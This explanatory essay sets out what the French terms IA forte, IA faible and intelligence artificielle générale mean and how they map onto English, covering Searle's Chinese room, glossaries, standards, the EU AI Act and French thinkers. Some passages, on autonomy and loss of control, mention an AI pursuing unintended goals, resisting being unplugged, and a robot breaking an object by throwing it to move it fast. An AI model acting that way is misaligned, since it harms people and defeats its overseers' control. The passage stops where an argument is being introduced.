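# "Intelligence artificielle générale", "IA forte" and "IA faible": what the French terms mean and how they match the English

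## The English terms and how they entered French

*IA forte* is the French for "strong AI" (*IA* stands for *intelligence artificielle*), and writers use it to mean three different things: the philosophical thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind, a conscious machine, or a machine with the full range of human abilities, whether or not it is conscious. The meaning of its opposite, *IA faible* ("weak AI"), varies accordingly. French also has a more direct term for a machine of general ability, *intelligence artificielle générale* (IAG), which translates "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) word for word. It means a machine able to do most or all of the cognitive work that humans do, though definitions differ on how capable the machine must be.

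A French author who calls *IA forte* impossible may be denying that programs can understand anything, or may be predicting that engineers will never build a system that matches human abilities. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Most of this ambiguity already existed in English before the terms were translated.

### Searle's thesis

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). He distinguished two views of what computer simulations of human thinking mean for psychology and philosophy. According to "weak" or "cautious" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things,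 and its program explains how humans understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI and introduced the term "strong AI" for the view he wanted to attack.

The attack is the Chinese room argument. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he sends back answers. With practice, these answers become as good as a native speaker's, and to an outsider they look as good as his answers to questions in English.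 But he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be sufficient for understanding. Better rules wouldn't help, because a person could follow those without understanding too.

Searle reports several replies, of which the "systems reply" bears most directly on the argument. It grants that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of person, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work outdoors. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the person's head now holds two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle objects that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, and that crediting it with understanding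 just because its answers are right begs the question. The objection has some force, but Searle's own answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't, which is close to what the systems reply disputes.

Searle's argument against strong AI allows for conscious machines. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he points out that people are themselves biological machines that think, and that, for all anyone knows, a machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might also have conscious thoughts. Such a machine would be consistent with his argument as long as its mind came from its physical workings and not merely from its program.

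This is why the first two meanings of *IA forte*, the thesis and the conscious machine, need separating. Searle himself did not always separate them. In the abstract of his 1980 article, he uses "strong AI" to mean the attempt to create intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something) artificially, which is a project to build something. A few lines later, he describes strong AI as "not about machines but about programs". The shift from a thesis to a thing that someone might build therefore began in the English text, before it was translated into French.

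### From minds to abilities

Textbooks shifted the meanings of the terms a little further. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines which do so are really thinking. Lamarche-Perrin (2012), in *Des collaborations possibles entre philosophie et intelligence artificielle*, a French master's thesis on how philosophy and AI research can help each other, adopts these definitions because they contrast simulated with genuine intelligence. Weak AI in this sense is no longer a research method for psychologists but an ambitious claim about machines. A machine that imitated every human ability perfectly, without being conscious, would prove it true.

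The bigger change came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used "strong" to describe ability. His Forbes essay *Long Live AI* (2005) described strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" and contrasted it with "narrow" rather than "weak" AI. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes the essay's definition of narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, such as routing e-mails, diagnosing heart disease or landing aircraft.

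Kurzweil's case for expecting strong AI shows how much the term's meaning had changed since Searle. Kurzweil estimated that a functional equivalent of the whole brain would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L computer then managed, and he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. The algorithms would come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he expected effective models of most of it within two decades. These predictions are about what a machine could do, but Searle asked whether doing it by running a program would amount to understanding, and faster computers don't settle that question.

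"Artificial general intelligence" has a separate history. Its earliest known definition is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race that no country could safely sit out. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. Gubrud adds that the systems do not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their job doesn't require, so the definition explicitly does not depend on whether they have minds.

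Hardly anyone adopted the phrase at the time, and others later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, were looking for a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. They had been calling it "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer later published the book under that title, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term.

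Goertzel had considered Kurzweil's term "strong AI" but rejected it for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak", which he thought insulting to existing systems, since IBM's Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in another sense. But Goertzel misdescribes that sense, crediting Searle with the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it had a mind should be presumed to have one. Searle used the term for a claim about programs, not a rule for judging behaviour, and he rejected that claim. Goertzel spread "AGI" partly to avoid confusion with Searle's term, so if he could misdescribe it, less specialised writers were likely to do so too.

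"Strong AI" remained in use after "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was introduced. Wiktionary's entry *artificial general intelligence* lists "strong artificial intelligence" as a synonym. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University's site, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) as the same thing. "Weak" also remained in use as a synonym for "narrow". The reference publisher EBSCO classifies chess programs as weak AI and, in the same passage, describes the best of them as unbeatable by humans.

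### Searle in French

Searle's work reached French readers in the middle of this drift, twenty years before Kurzweil's essay. The first book was *Du cerveau au savoir* (1985) ("From the brain to knowledge"), Catherine Chaleyssin's translation of Searle's 1984 BBC radio lectures. In spring 1987, the first issue of the journal Quaderni, *Genèse de l'intelligence artificielle*, published the 1980 article as "Esprits, cerveaux et programmes", translated by Eric Duyckaerts. A French version under the same title also appeared in 1987 in *Vues de l'esprit*, the French edition of Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I*.

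Duyckaerts's translation stays close to the English. In the passages that Lamarche-Perrin reproduces, the computer in weak AI is "un outil très puissant" (a very powerful tool). In strong AI, the computer, "programmé de façon appropriée", "est réellement un esprit" (suitably programmed, it really is a mind). Neither definition implies a machine of general ability or a conscious robot, so a French reader in 1987 who relied on this translation would have understood the distinction as Searle drew it.

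Not every French-speaking philosopher used the adjectives *forte* and *faible*. In *Intelligence et intentionalité* (1991), a reply to Searle, Maryvonne Longeart wrote that the Chinese room tends to show that "l'intelligence artificielle au sens propre du terme" (artificial intelligence in the proper sense of the term) is impossible. Searle had invited this usage by announcing that "AI" without an adjective would mean the strong version from then on. Boss and Longeart (1993) wrote that *intelligence artificielle* may express either the ambition to recreate, transform or develop intelligence by artificial means, or the ambition to simulate it in models that imitate some aspects of natural intelligence. This distinction is close to Searle's, but it is between projects, which can succeed or fail in practice in a way that a thesis about programs can't.

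### What the article does

French grammar adds something of its own. English can use "strong AI" bare, as in Searle's "According to weak AI". A French noun in the same position normally needs an article, so Duyckaerts writes "Pour l'IA faible", literally "for the weak AI". (Headings and paired terms can do without, as in Lamarche-Perrin's "entre IA faible et IA forte", "between weak AI and strong AI".)

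With the definite article, *l'IA forte* can have several meanings. *L'IA forte est fausse*, "strong AI is false", can only be about a thesis, since machines aren't true or false. *L'IA forte progresse*, "strong AI is advancing", is about a field of research or a technology. If a text has already introduced a particular machine, *l'IA forte* can also refer to that machine, where English would say "the strong AI". With the indefinite article, *une IA forte*, "a strong AI", refers to a machine, and plurals such as *des IA fortes* also refer to machines. Lamarche-Perrin marks a related difference with capital letters, writing *Intelligence Artificielle* for the discipline and *intelligences artificielles*, in the lower-case plural, for the things it tries to make.

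The test is easy to apply, and a translator who turns "strong AI" into *une IA forte* has already decided that the author meant a machine. The reader still needs the surrounding text to tell whether the term means a machine that has experiences or one that can do any job.

### Two questions in place of one label

Asking separately about mind and about ability removes most of the confusion.

| System | Does it have a mind? | How wide is its ability? | *IA forte* or *IA faible*? |
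|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Hardly anyone thinks so | One game | *Faible* on both questions |
| A leading model of 2026 | Disputed; on Searle's argument, its program alone cannot give it one | Wide: conversation, software, mathematics and much else. Whether that amounts to AGI depends on the definition | *Faible* for those who follow Searle; open on ability |
| An imagined system that does all human cognitive work and experiences nothing | No, if a mind requires experience | As wide as a human's | *Faible* on mind, *forte* on ability |

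The imagined system is AGI by Gubrud's definition, which doesn't require consciousness, and strong AI by Kurzweil's. The arms race that worried Gubrud would go ahead whether or not the machines were conscious. A philosopher can still correctly call the system *IA faible*, meaning that it only simulates a mind, but a reader who takes *faible* to mean "limited to particular tasks" will wrongly conclude that it can't do much.

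Even the answer to the first question depends on which test of "genuine" intelligence one chooses. Lamarche-Perrin lists several that people have used, including human-like inner workings, consciousness and intentionality, and warns that the meaning of *IA forte* changes with the test. Someone who thinks understanding doesn't require experience could still conclude that the imagined system has a mind.

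*Faible* can also mislead because in everyday French it means feeble, much as "weak" does in English. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The result is not feeble, but it doesn't refute Searle, because he already assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. A follower of Searle can still call the model *IA faible*, though this stretches the original term, since weak AI in 1980 meant using computers to study the mind and the model was used on a geometry problem.

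## What official glossaries, standards and translations prescribe

Public terminology databases and glossaries differ in how they handle *IA forte* and *intelligence artificielle générale*. Quebec's language office has defined the terms separately, a French research thesaurus lists their English equivalents as synonyms, and the French state's booklet of key AI terms includes neither.

### Quebec's two definitions

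Quebec law puts the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF) in charge of the province's terminology policy, as the office's *Politique éditoriale de la Vitrine linguistique* (2022) explains. In its entry *intelligence artificielle générale*, the OQLF defines IAG as AI "capable d'effectuer toutes tâches cognitives propres à l'humain" (able to perform all the cognitive tasks proper to humans). The definition does not require consciousness. *Propres à* can mean "peculiar to" as well as "characteristic of", and on the narrower reading the definition would require less each time a machine learned to do something that only people could do before. Presumably the OQLF means all the cognitive tasks that people do.

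The OQLF defines *IA forte* differently. Its entry *intelligence artificielle forte* describes a system designed to imitate the working of human intelligence as a whole, with the capacity "de se questionner, d'analyser et de comprendre ses raisonnements" (to question itself, and to analyse and understand its reasoning). The entry *intelligence artificielle faible* describes weak AI as imitating one specific part of human intelligence to carry out one or more particular tasks.

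People question and analyse their own reasoning, so an IAG, which performs every human cognitive task, would have to do this too. The self-understanding required of *IA forte* therefore adds something only if *comprendre* ("understand") means having a mind, and not just being able to find one's own mistakes. The OQLF doesn't specify which. The two terms do differ on imitation. A machine that did all human cognitive work by methods nothing like ours would be an IAG, but not an *IA forte*, which is designed to imitate human intelligence. Both definitions describe machines, so neither is Searle's thesis.

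The definitions of *forte* and *faible* also leave a gap. A leading model of 2026 does too much to fit *faible*, which covers only a "specific portion" of human intelligence, but it doesn't clearly imitate the whole, as *forte* requires.

The OQLF accepts *IA forte* even though it is a calque, a word-for-word translation of a foreign expression. Its reasons are that the term fits Quebec usage, that specialists don't object to it, and that *fort* can mean "greater or higher than normal". Because that last sense describes degree, it suits Kurzweil's use of "strong", for a wide range of abilities, better than it suits a requirement that an AI understand its own reasoning.

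These definitions were current in 2025 and may have changed since. Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026) reports that the OQLF released an updated AI vocabulary on 7 May 2026, covering more than 200 concepts; an earlier OQLF vocabulary had 85 entries. The blogger tdhock, a professor in Sherbrooke, lists some favourite terms from the new vocabulary, including "intelligence artificielle forte/générale" for "strong AI / artificial general intelligence" and "faible/restreinte" for "weak/narrow". Slashes elsewhere in the list mostly join synonyms, so the OQLF may have merged its entries for *IA forte* and IAG, or the blogger may have put neighbouring entries on one line to save space. If the OQLF did merge them, it had to change at least one definition, so that either an *IA forte* no longer has to understand its reasoning or an IAG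 now does.

Smaller lexicons also mix range with understanding. DataFranca's *Intelligence artificielle faible*, an entry in a French-English AI lexicon, defines weak AI as AI that reproduces intelligent behaviour in a precise domain and can't understand its actions. Its example is a system expert at chess but hopeless at cooking. A system that handled hundreds of domains without understanding any of them would meet half of the definition. The entry gives *IA restreinte* and *IA étroite* (both "narrow AI") as French synonyms, but only "weak AI" in English, so a translator who relies on it will translate *IA étroite* as "weak AI". A lexicon from ULB, a university in Brussels, explains *IA faible* by range, and its example is a system that plays Go very well but can't play chess.

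### A lower bar in the international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) require much less of AGI than the OQLF does. Their standard 22989, *Information technology* (2022), sets out a common AI vocabulary for companies, governments and other standards bodies. It defines general AI, or AGI, as any system that handles many different tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". Its opposite, narrow AI, focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem.

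The definition doesn't specify how broad the range must be or who has to be satisfied. Leading models of 2026 arguably meet it already. But a note to the definition adds that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. This is close to Quebec's IAG, except that the OQLF counts only cognitive tasks, while the note, taken literally, also includes physical ones.

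The standard does not list "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI. One of its clauses is headed "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", which suggests that ISO/IEC see the second pair of terms as replacing the first. The introduction also says that words such as "understanding" and "learning" are not meant to anthropomorphise AI systems, and a note on "knowledge" specifies that in AI the word doesn't imply any act of understanding.

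Loterre, a French platform for scientific vocabularies, does not keep this separation. Its vocabulary of natural language processing reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of AGI, with the note, and lists "strong AI" and "strong artificial intelligence" as synonyms. A reader who relies on the entry will conclude that strong AI means doing a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, and that it may therefore already exist. The only French equivalents given are *AGI* and *intelligence artificielle générale*. A translator who used the entry for an article on the Chinese room would therefore translate "strong AI" with a term that refers to ability, although the argument is about minds.

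### What the French state has left out

In France, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, attached to the prime minister's office, chooses French equivalents for new foreign terms and publishes them in the *Journal officiel*, the official gazette. Under a 1996 decree, government departments must use the published terms in place of the foreign ones. The commission's *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) collects fifty of these terms, more than half of them from the 2020s. It includes *IA générative*, defined in 2024 as the branch of AI that uses generative models to produce text, graphics or audiovisual content. Its English index has no entry for AGI or for strong, weak or narrow AI.

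A civil servant who looks in the booklet for a French equivalent of AGI won't find one. The booklet is a selection of fifty terms, so the omission doesn't mean that the commission rejected *IA forte* or *intelligence artificielle générale*.

The commission's recommended French term for "foundation model" is defined without reference to generality. In English, a foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many different tasks. The commission recommends *modèle génératif* ("generative model") and advises against *modèle de fondation*, which tdhock lists among the terms in Quebec's 2026 vocabulary. The commission defines a *modèle génératif* as a model that generates data comparable to the data it was trained on. It includes generality in a separate entry, *modèle préentraîné* ("pretrained model"), which developers can reuse for a wide variety of tasks.

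### One acronym for two things

IAG abbreviates both *intelligence artificielle générale* and *intelligence artificielle générative*, since both adjectives come last and begin with *g*. The OQLF's entry *intelligence artificielle générative* lists IAG among the preferred terms for generative AI. The English abbreviations mostly differ because "general" is in the middle of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), while "generative" comes first in "generative AI", which people usually shorten to GenAI.

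Canada's federal Translation Bureau has used the acronym IAG for both artificial general intelligence and generative AI. Its *Notions traitées en IA depuis 2015*, a list of AI terms published in 2019, before ChatGPT, approved IAG for *intelligence artificielle générale*. Specialists from three Canadian universities and Microsoft Canada had validated the choice. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terminology Concept Map*, however, gives "IA générative (IAG)". A reader who knows only one meaning will misread texts that use the other. For example, they might take *L'IAG est déjà dans les écoles* ("IAG is already in schools"), a commonplace about generative AI, for a startling claim about AGI.

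To distinguish *intelligence artificielle générale* from *intelligence artificielle générative*, some writers use *IAg*, with a small final letter. The OQLF mentions this variant in both of its entries but doesn't specify which concept takes the small *g*. A reader who sees *IAg* therefore can't tell which meaning the author chose, and the variant doesn't help in speech. The OQLF's advice to write the term out in full first, followed by the abbreviation in brackets, works better. The OQLF also accepts the short forms *IA générale* and *IA générative*. The French commission gives *IA générative* as the only French short form, though its entry includes IAG among the Catalan equivalents.

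### "General AI" or "AI in general"?

The order of the adjectives causes a smaller problem. In "artificial general intelligence", "general" is next to "intelligence", and the phrase means a general intelligence that is artificial. *Intelligence artificielle générale* keeps *intelligence artificielle* together and adds *générale* at the end. French readers know *intelligence artificielle* as the name of a field, and the OQLF's entry for the term defines it that way. After the name of a field, *générale* often means the general part of that field, as in *linguistique générale*, the study of language in general. A newcomer could therefore take *les risques de l'intelligence artificielle générale* to mean "the risks of AI in general".

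*Intelligence générale artificielle* would keep the English structure, and its abbreviation, IGA, would not clash with the one for generative AI. But the Canadian lists and Loterre all use *intelligence artificielle générale*.

Writers can easily prevent *intelligence artificielle générale* from being misread as "AI in general". A writer who means AI in general would normally write *l'IA en général*, and with the article *une*, *intelligence artificielle générale* must refer to a machine, just as *une IA forte* must. "General AI" can be misread in the same way in English, and ISO/IEC list it first among their names for AGI. They reduce the risk by defining "artificial intelligence" as a field of research and development, "AI system" as what that field produces, and general AI as a kind of system.

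### *Usage général* in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, introduced another term containing *général*. In the French version, "general-purpose AI models" are *modèles d'IA à usage général*. All official language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic, so the French wording has the same legal force as the English.

In English, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The French version matches this almost word for word, with "présente une généralité significative" and "capable d'exécuter de manière compétente un large éventail de tâches distinctes". Both versions add that developers must be able to integrate the model into a variety of other systems or applications, and both exclude models used only for research, development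 or prototyping before they reach the market.

The definition does not compare the model with a human being. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. That is small by 2026 standards. A company that tells French regulators it has an *IA à usage général* is therefore placing its product in a legal category, not announcing AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the same distinction in English. Its subject is general-purpose AI, which already exists, while it describes AGI as a possible future system that would match or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

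A careful reader can tell *IA à usage général* from *IA générale* by the adjective's gender. It is masculine in the first, where it describes *usage* ("use"), and feminine in the second, where it describes the intelligence. But the feminine form adds only a silent *e*, which is easy to miss.

The definitions also contribute to the confusion. The Act's test for general-purpose AI, "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", is very close to the ISO/IEC test for AGI, which is performing a broad range of tasks at a satisfactory level. A lawyer who used the ISO/IEC standard to interpret the Act could reasonably decide that general-purpose AI and AGI are nearly the same thing, but one who used Quebec's definition of IAG would see a wide gap between them. *IA à usage général* is clearly distinct from AGI only if AGI is defined as AI at or near human level.

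The French version of the Act also uses two different words where the English repeats "purpose". It has *usage* in its term for "general-purpose" and *destination* in its term for "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use a provider intends for a system.

### The equivalents

Five of the French terms in the table appear in the glossaries or the law already discussed. Human-level, transformative and frontier AI have no entry in the French commission's booklet, so the table gives common literal translations for them. French also has no settled equivalents for "safety" and "security", because the use of *sûreté* and *sécurité* varies by field. *Sûreté* means protection against accidents in nuclear power but against attacks in aviation, and Canada's AI Safety Institute uses *sécurité* in its French name.

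"Superintelligence" is the same word in French and English. The Bureau de la traduction gives it two meanings: an intelligence superior to that of human beings, and a living being or artificial agent that has one. Under this definition, any margin over humans is enough and the agent needn't be a machine, whereas writers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) usually mean an AI far beyond human ability.

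| English | French | What French keeps or loses |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | *Intelligence artificielle générale*, *IA générale*, IAG | Keeps the breadth of ability. Loses the unit "general intelligence", and the acronym may mean generative AI |
| Narrow AI | *IA restreinte*, *IA étroite*; often *IA faible* | *Restreinte* and *étroite* keep the limited range. *Faible* can suggest poor performance or a merely simulated mind |
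| Strong AI | *IA forte* | Keeps all the ambiguity of the English |
| Human-level AI | *IA de niveau humain* | Keeps the comparison with people, and the vagueness about which people and which tasks |
| Transformative AI | *IA transformatrice* | Keeps the idea of change. Easily loses the scale, since the English term usually means effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution |
| Superintelligence | *Superintelligence* | Loses nothing |
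| General-purpose AI | *IA à usage général* | Keeps the legal definition. Loses the link with "intended purpose" |
| Frontier AI | *IA de pointe* | Keeps the sense of "most advanced". Loses the image of a moving boundary, and also translates "cutting-edge AI" |

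## How French philosophers and scientists argue with the terms

Some French authors use the word order that the glossaries avoid. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2026), the philosopher Daniel Andler and Mehdi Khamassi, a cognitive scientist who works on robots, mostly write *intelligence générale artificielle*, or IGA. They finished this chapter in October 2025 for a collective volume that the publisher Odile Jacob announced for autumn 2026. In it they separate three things that French speakers all call *IA*: the research programme, the systems it produces, and the property those systems are supposed to have. Andler was less strict in a 2023 text for the World Policy Conference, where he used "thinking machine", IGA and "human-level intelligence" as names for a single revived dream.

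Andler and Khamassi begin with the fact that intelligence has no agreed definition. People recognise examples of it, which is enough for reporting that a computer plays chess or recommends a restaurant. But showing that AI will never be able to do some human tasks requires a definition that marks the limits of intelligence, and people's ideas of it differ too much to yield one. Those who announce human-level AI have the same problem, because they can't say how close it is without knowing what it consists of.

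Andler and Khamassi compare several definitions of IGA and find none of them entirely clear. The least demanding comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. It covers information tasks that people can do and can state in ordinary language, and whose results they can measure. A more demanding definition requires everything that human intelligence can do. The most demanding requires an intelligence of the same kind as ours. Andler and Khamassi compare this to a synthetic substance, which chemists make with the same composition as the natural one. An *ersatz*, by contrast, does the same job with a different composition.

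"Synthetic" and "ersatz" avoid some of the problems with *forte* and *faible*. An ersatz can outdo the original, as chess programs do, and the word doesn't imply that an ersatz can do only one thing.

Some of the chapter's evidence about current systems quickly went out of date, but the definitions don't depend on it. Andler and Khamassi cite ChatGPT's answer that if five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun, thirty shirts take thirty hours. Leading models no longer make this mistake.

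### Goals of one's own

Andler and Khamassi do regard it as certain that a general AI would need some autonomy, meaning the capacity to set its own goals and actions and to organise those actions to reach the goals. This is because human intelligence finds new problems as well as solving given ones, and they think only an autonomous system could do both.

Writers on alignment usually separate breadth of ability from having goals of one's own. *La dernière invention ?*, an article from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, quotes an early example. The mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition doesn't specify what goals the machine has, if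 any, and docility is a separate condition. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. By Andler and Khamassi's condition, such a system couldn't be general, however much it could do.

In their chapter, *générale* therefore requires more of a machine than "general" usually does in English. They write that IGA may never arrive partly because they doubt that a machine could have purposes of its own. An English-speaking reader could take them to mean only that some jobs will always need a person.

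Their main argument for the condition comes from robotics. Suppose robots have to leave a large maze whose exit is in the north, but the only route first runs a long way south. If designers select robots by their distance from the exit, they discard the ones that go south, and no robot gets out. If they add a bonus for new or unusual paths, some of the robots that go south survive the selection, and their successors can find the exit. Andler and Khamassi conclude that robots need a kind of curiosity, and so some autonomy, to solve hard problems.

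But the designers still chose the goal of leaving the maze. Reviewing the philosopher Thibaut Giraud's book in *Robots parleurs*, Anselin (2026) reports his useful distinction between three kinds of autonomy a system may have: of means (planning how to reach a goal), of ends (choosing its goals) and of values (changing its principles). The maze example supports the claim that a general AI needs autonomy of means, including the choice of intermediate steps, and most alignment writers would accept this. The example doesn't show that a general AI needs autonomy of ends, which the phrase "its own goals" suggests.

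Andler and Khamassi distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. Their example of derived autonomy is an "autonomous" submarine that chooses its path through a wreck but whose operator chose the mission. They say that fears of an AI attacking humanity assume original autonomy, an idea they find hard to give any substance. But their own chapter gives an example of harm from a derived goal, in which a robot told to move an object as fast as possible may throw it and break it. Alignment researchers worry about this sort of failure in more capable systems, and it doesn't require the robot to choose its own goals.

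### LeCun, Julia and Ganascia

Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of deep learning, objects to the word "general" for a different reason. He takes the word to mean something close to "able to handle any problem", and he denies that people are general in this sense. At an event in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "human intelligence is actually quite specialized" and that "AGI" was therefore a misnomer. His group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, which they pronounced like the French word for "friend". In a later webcast, quoted in Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?*, he added that other animals do better than people at some tasks. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can grasp.

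Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be good at every problem, but a system can be general in the weaker sense that it can learn a very wide range of things. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two meanings "general" has.

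LeCun's objection also has little force against definitions that compare machines with people. Quebec's definition requires IAG to do all human cognitive tasks, even if human cognition turns out to be a specialised bundle of abilities. LeCun objects to the name, but he isn't predicting that machines will remain below human level. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that a 2026 paper he co-wrote proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A French reader who hears that LeCun rejects *l'intelligence artificielle générale* would therefore be wrong to conclude that he thinks it is impossible.

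Since 2025 LeCun has changed jobs and the labels he uses, but he still makes the same objection. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs; he was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His forecast is about methods. A news item from NYU (2026) summarises his warning in January that the industry's emphasis on large language models risks leading to a "dead end". He is mainly concerned with systems that understand the physical world. The warning looks weak for mathematics, because OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture four months later, but a proof in geometry is not much evidence about systems of that kind.

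The engineer Luc Julia makes a broader denial in the title of a 2019 book and a talk, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence doesn't exist"). In the talk, he contrasts the machines of Hollywood films with a toolbox of specialised tools. He denies only that the film machines, which he identifies with true AGI, exist. He also expects more specialised AIs in the future, according to the school Franklin Paris's notes on one of his talks.

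The toolbox comparison suits a chess program or a spam filter, but it describes the leading models of 2026 badly because each of them does many kinds of work. Julia could reply that these models still aren't what Hollywood promised, but then his claim that AI doesn't exist would no longer support a forecast that AI will stay specialised. He has not withdrawn the claim. Outgoing's *Luc Julia présente son essai « IA génératives, pas créatives »* (2025) advertised his new book, whose subtitle adds one word to the old title, saying that AI *n'existe (toujours) pas*, "(still) doesn't exist".

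The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is more interested in how the predicted machine got its name. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he criticises the shift in the meaning of "strong AI" from Searle's thesis to a machine that futurists predict. The Singularity is the predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence and progress escapes human control. The publisher's description of the book calls belief in it a new millenarianism. The term's meaning did change between Searle and Kurzweil, but that doesn't mean nobody can build the machine.

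Ganascia also questions the motives of industry leaders who sound the alarm about AI. Andler and Khamassi cite him for the view that these leaders are marketing AI and presenting themselves as indispensable experts to governments that might regulate them. Nicolas Rougier writes more bluntly in a set of teaching slides that generative AI won't lead to *l'intelligence artificielle générale*, and that the notion mainly serves to distract people from real problems. The slides also list "Singularité (AGI)" as one item, which combines a kind of system with a prediction about what would follow from it. Some executives may well have the motives Ganascia describes, but the charge fits Bengio less, since he is a university professor who asks for stricter control of the industry.

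### Bengio and Giraud

Bengio uses "AGI" to refer to ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which he co-signed, defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The French version of the abstract uses *intelligence artificielle générale (IAG)* and contrasts it with today's *IA spécialisée*. The definition does not require subjective experience. It also avoids LeCun's objection, because its standard is an educated human, however specialised that human may be.

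Bengio warns about systems that combine this kind of ability with goals that people didn't intend. In January 2026 he discussed loss of control with the French journalist HugoDécrypte and, according to Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), explained why "just unplug it" is not an adequate answer. French summaries of such views often don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Storchan (2026) counts Bengio among the most prominent critics of "superintelligence" or *intelligence artificielle générale*, and La Vie des idées (2025) also gives *intelligence artificielle générale* as another name for superintelligence. But a system as able as an educated adult would be AGI by the definition Bengio signed, and it would not be far beyond human ability, as a superintelligence would be.

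Giraud, known on YouTube as "Monsieur Phi", opens *La Parole aux machines* (2025) with the claim that "nous avons perdu le monopole du langage" (we have lost the monopoly on language). He criticises Julia, among others, in the book. Anselin describes one experiment that Giraud uses against the idea that language models merely repeat fragments of text. Researchers trained a model only on chess games written as lists of moves. Some of its artificial neurons then responded to whether a piece stood on a given square, and when the researchers changed the values of those neurons, the model's next moves changed as if the piece had gone. The model had apparently built some representation of the board.

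This is evidence of understanding if one accepts Giraud's functionalism, the theory that a mental state, such as a belief, is defined by its causes, its effects and its links with other states, whatever it is made of. Giraud therefore answers the Chinese room with a version of the systems reply. Functionalism is close to what Searle called strong AI, so Giraud comes close to defending *IA forte* in its original sense, which is different from predicting AGI.

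Anselin finds it odd that Giraud credits language models with autonomy of values while also describing them as simulators with no intentions of their own. A complex statistical system might simply behave unpredictably when conditions change. But Anselin grants that autonomy and unpredictability can look alike in their practical effects, including how dangerous they are. For someone trying to keep a system under control, that concession matters more than the choice of description.

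### An argument that changes the meaning of *IA forte*

Because French authors use these words so differently, a reader can put together an argument like this one from claims that each sound familiar:

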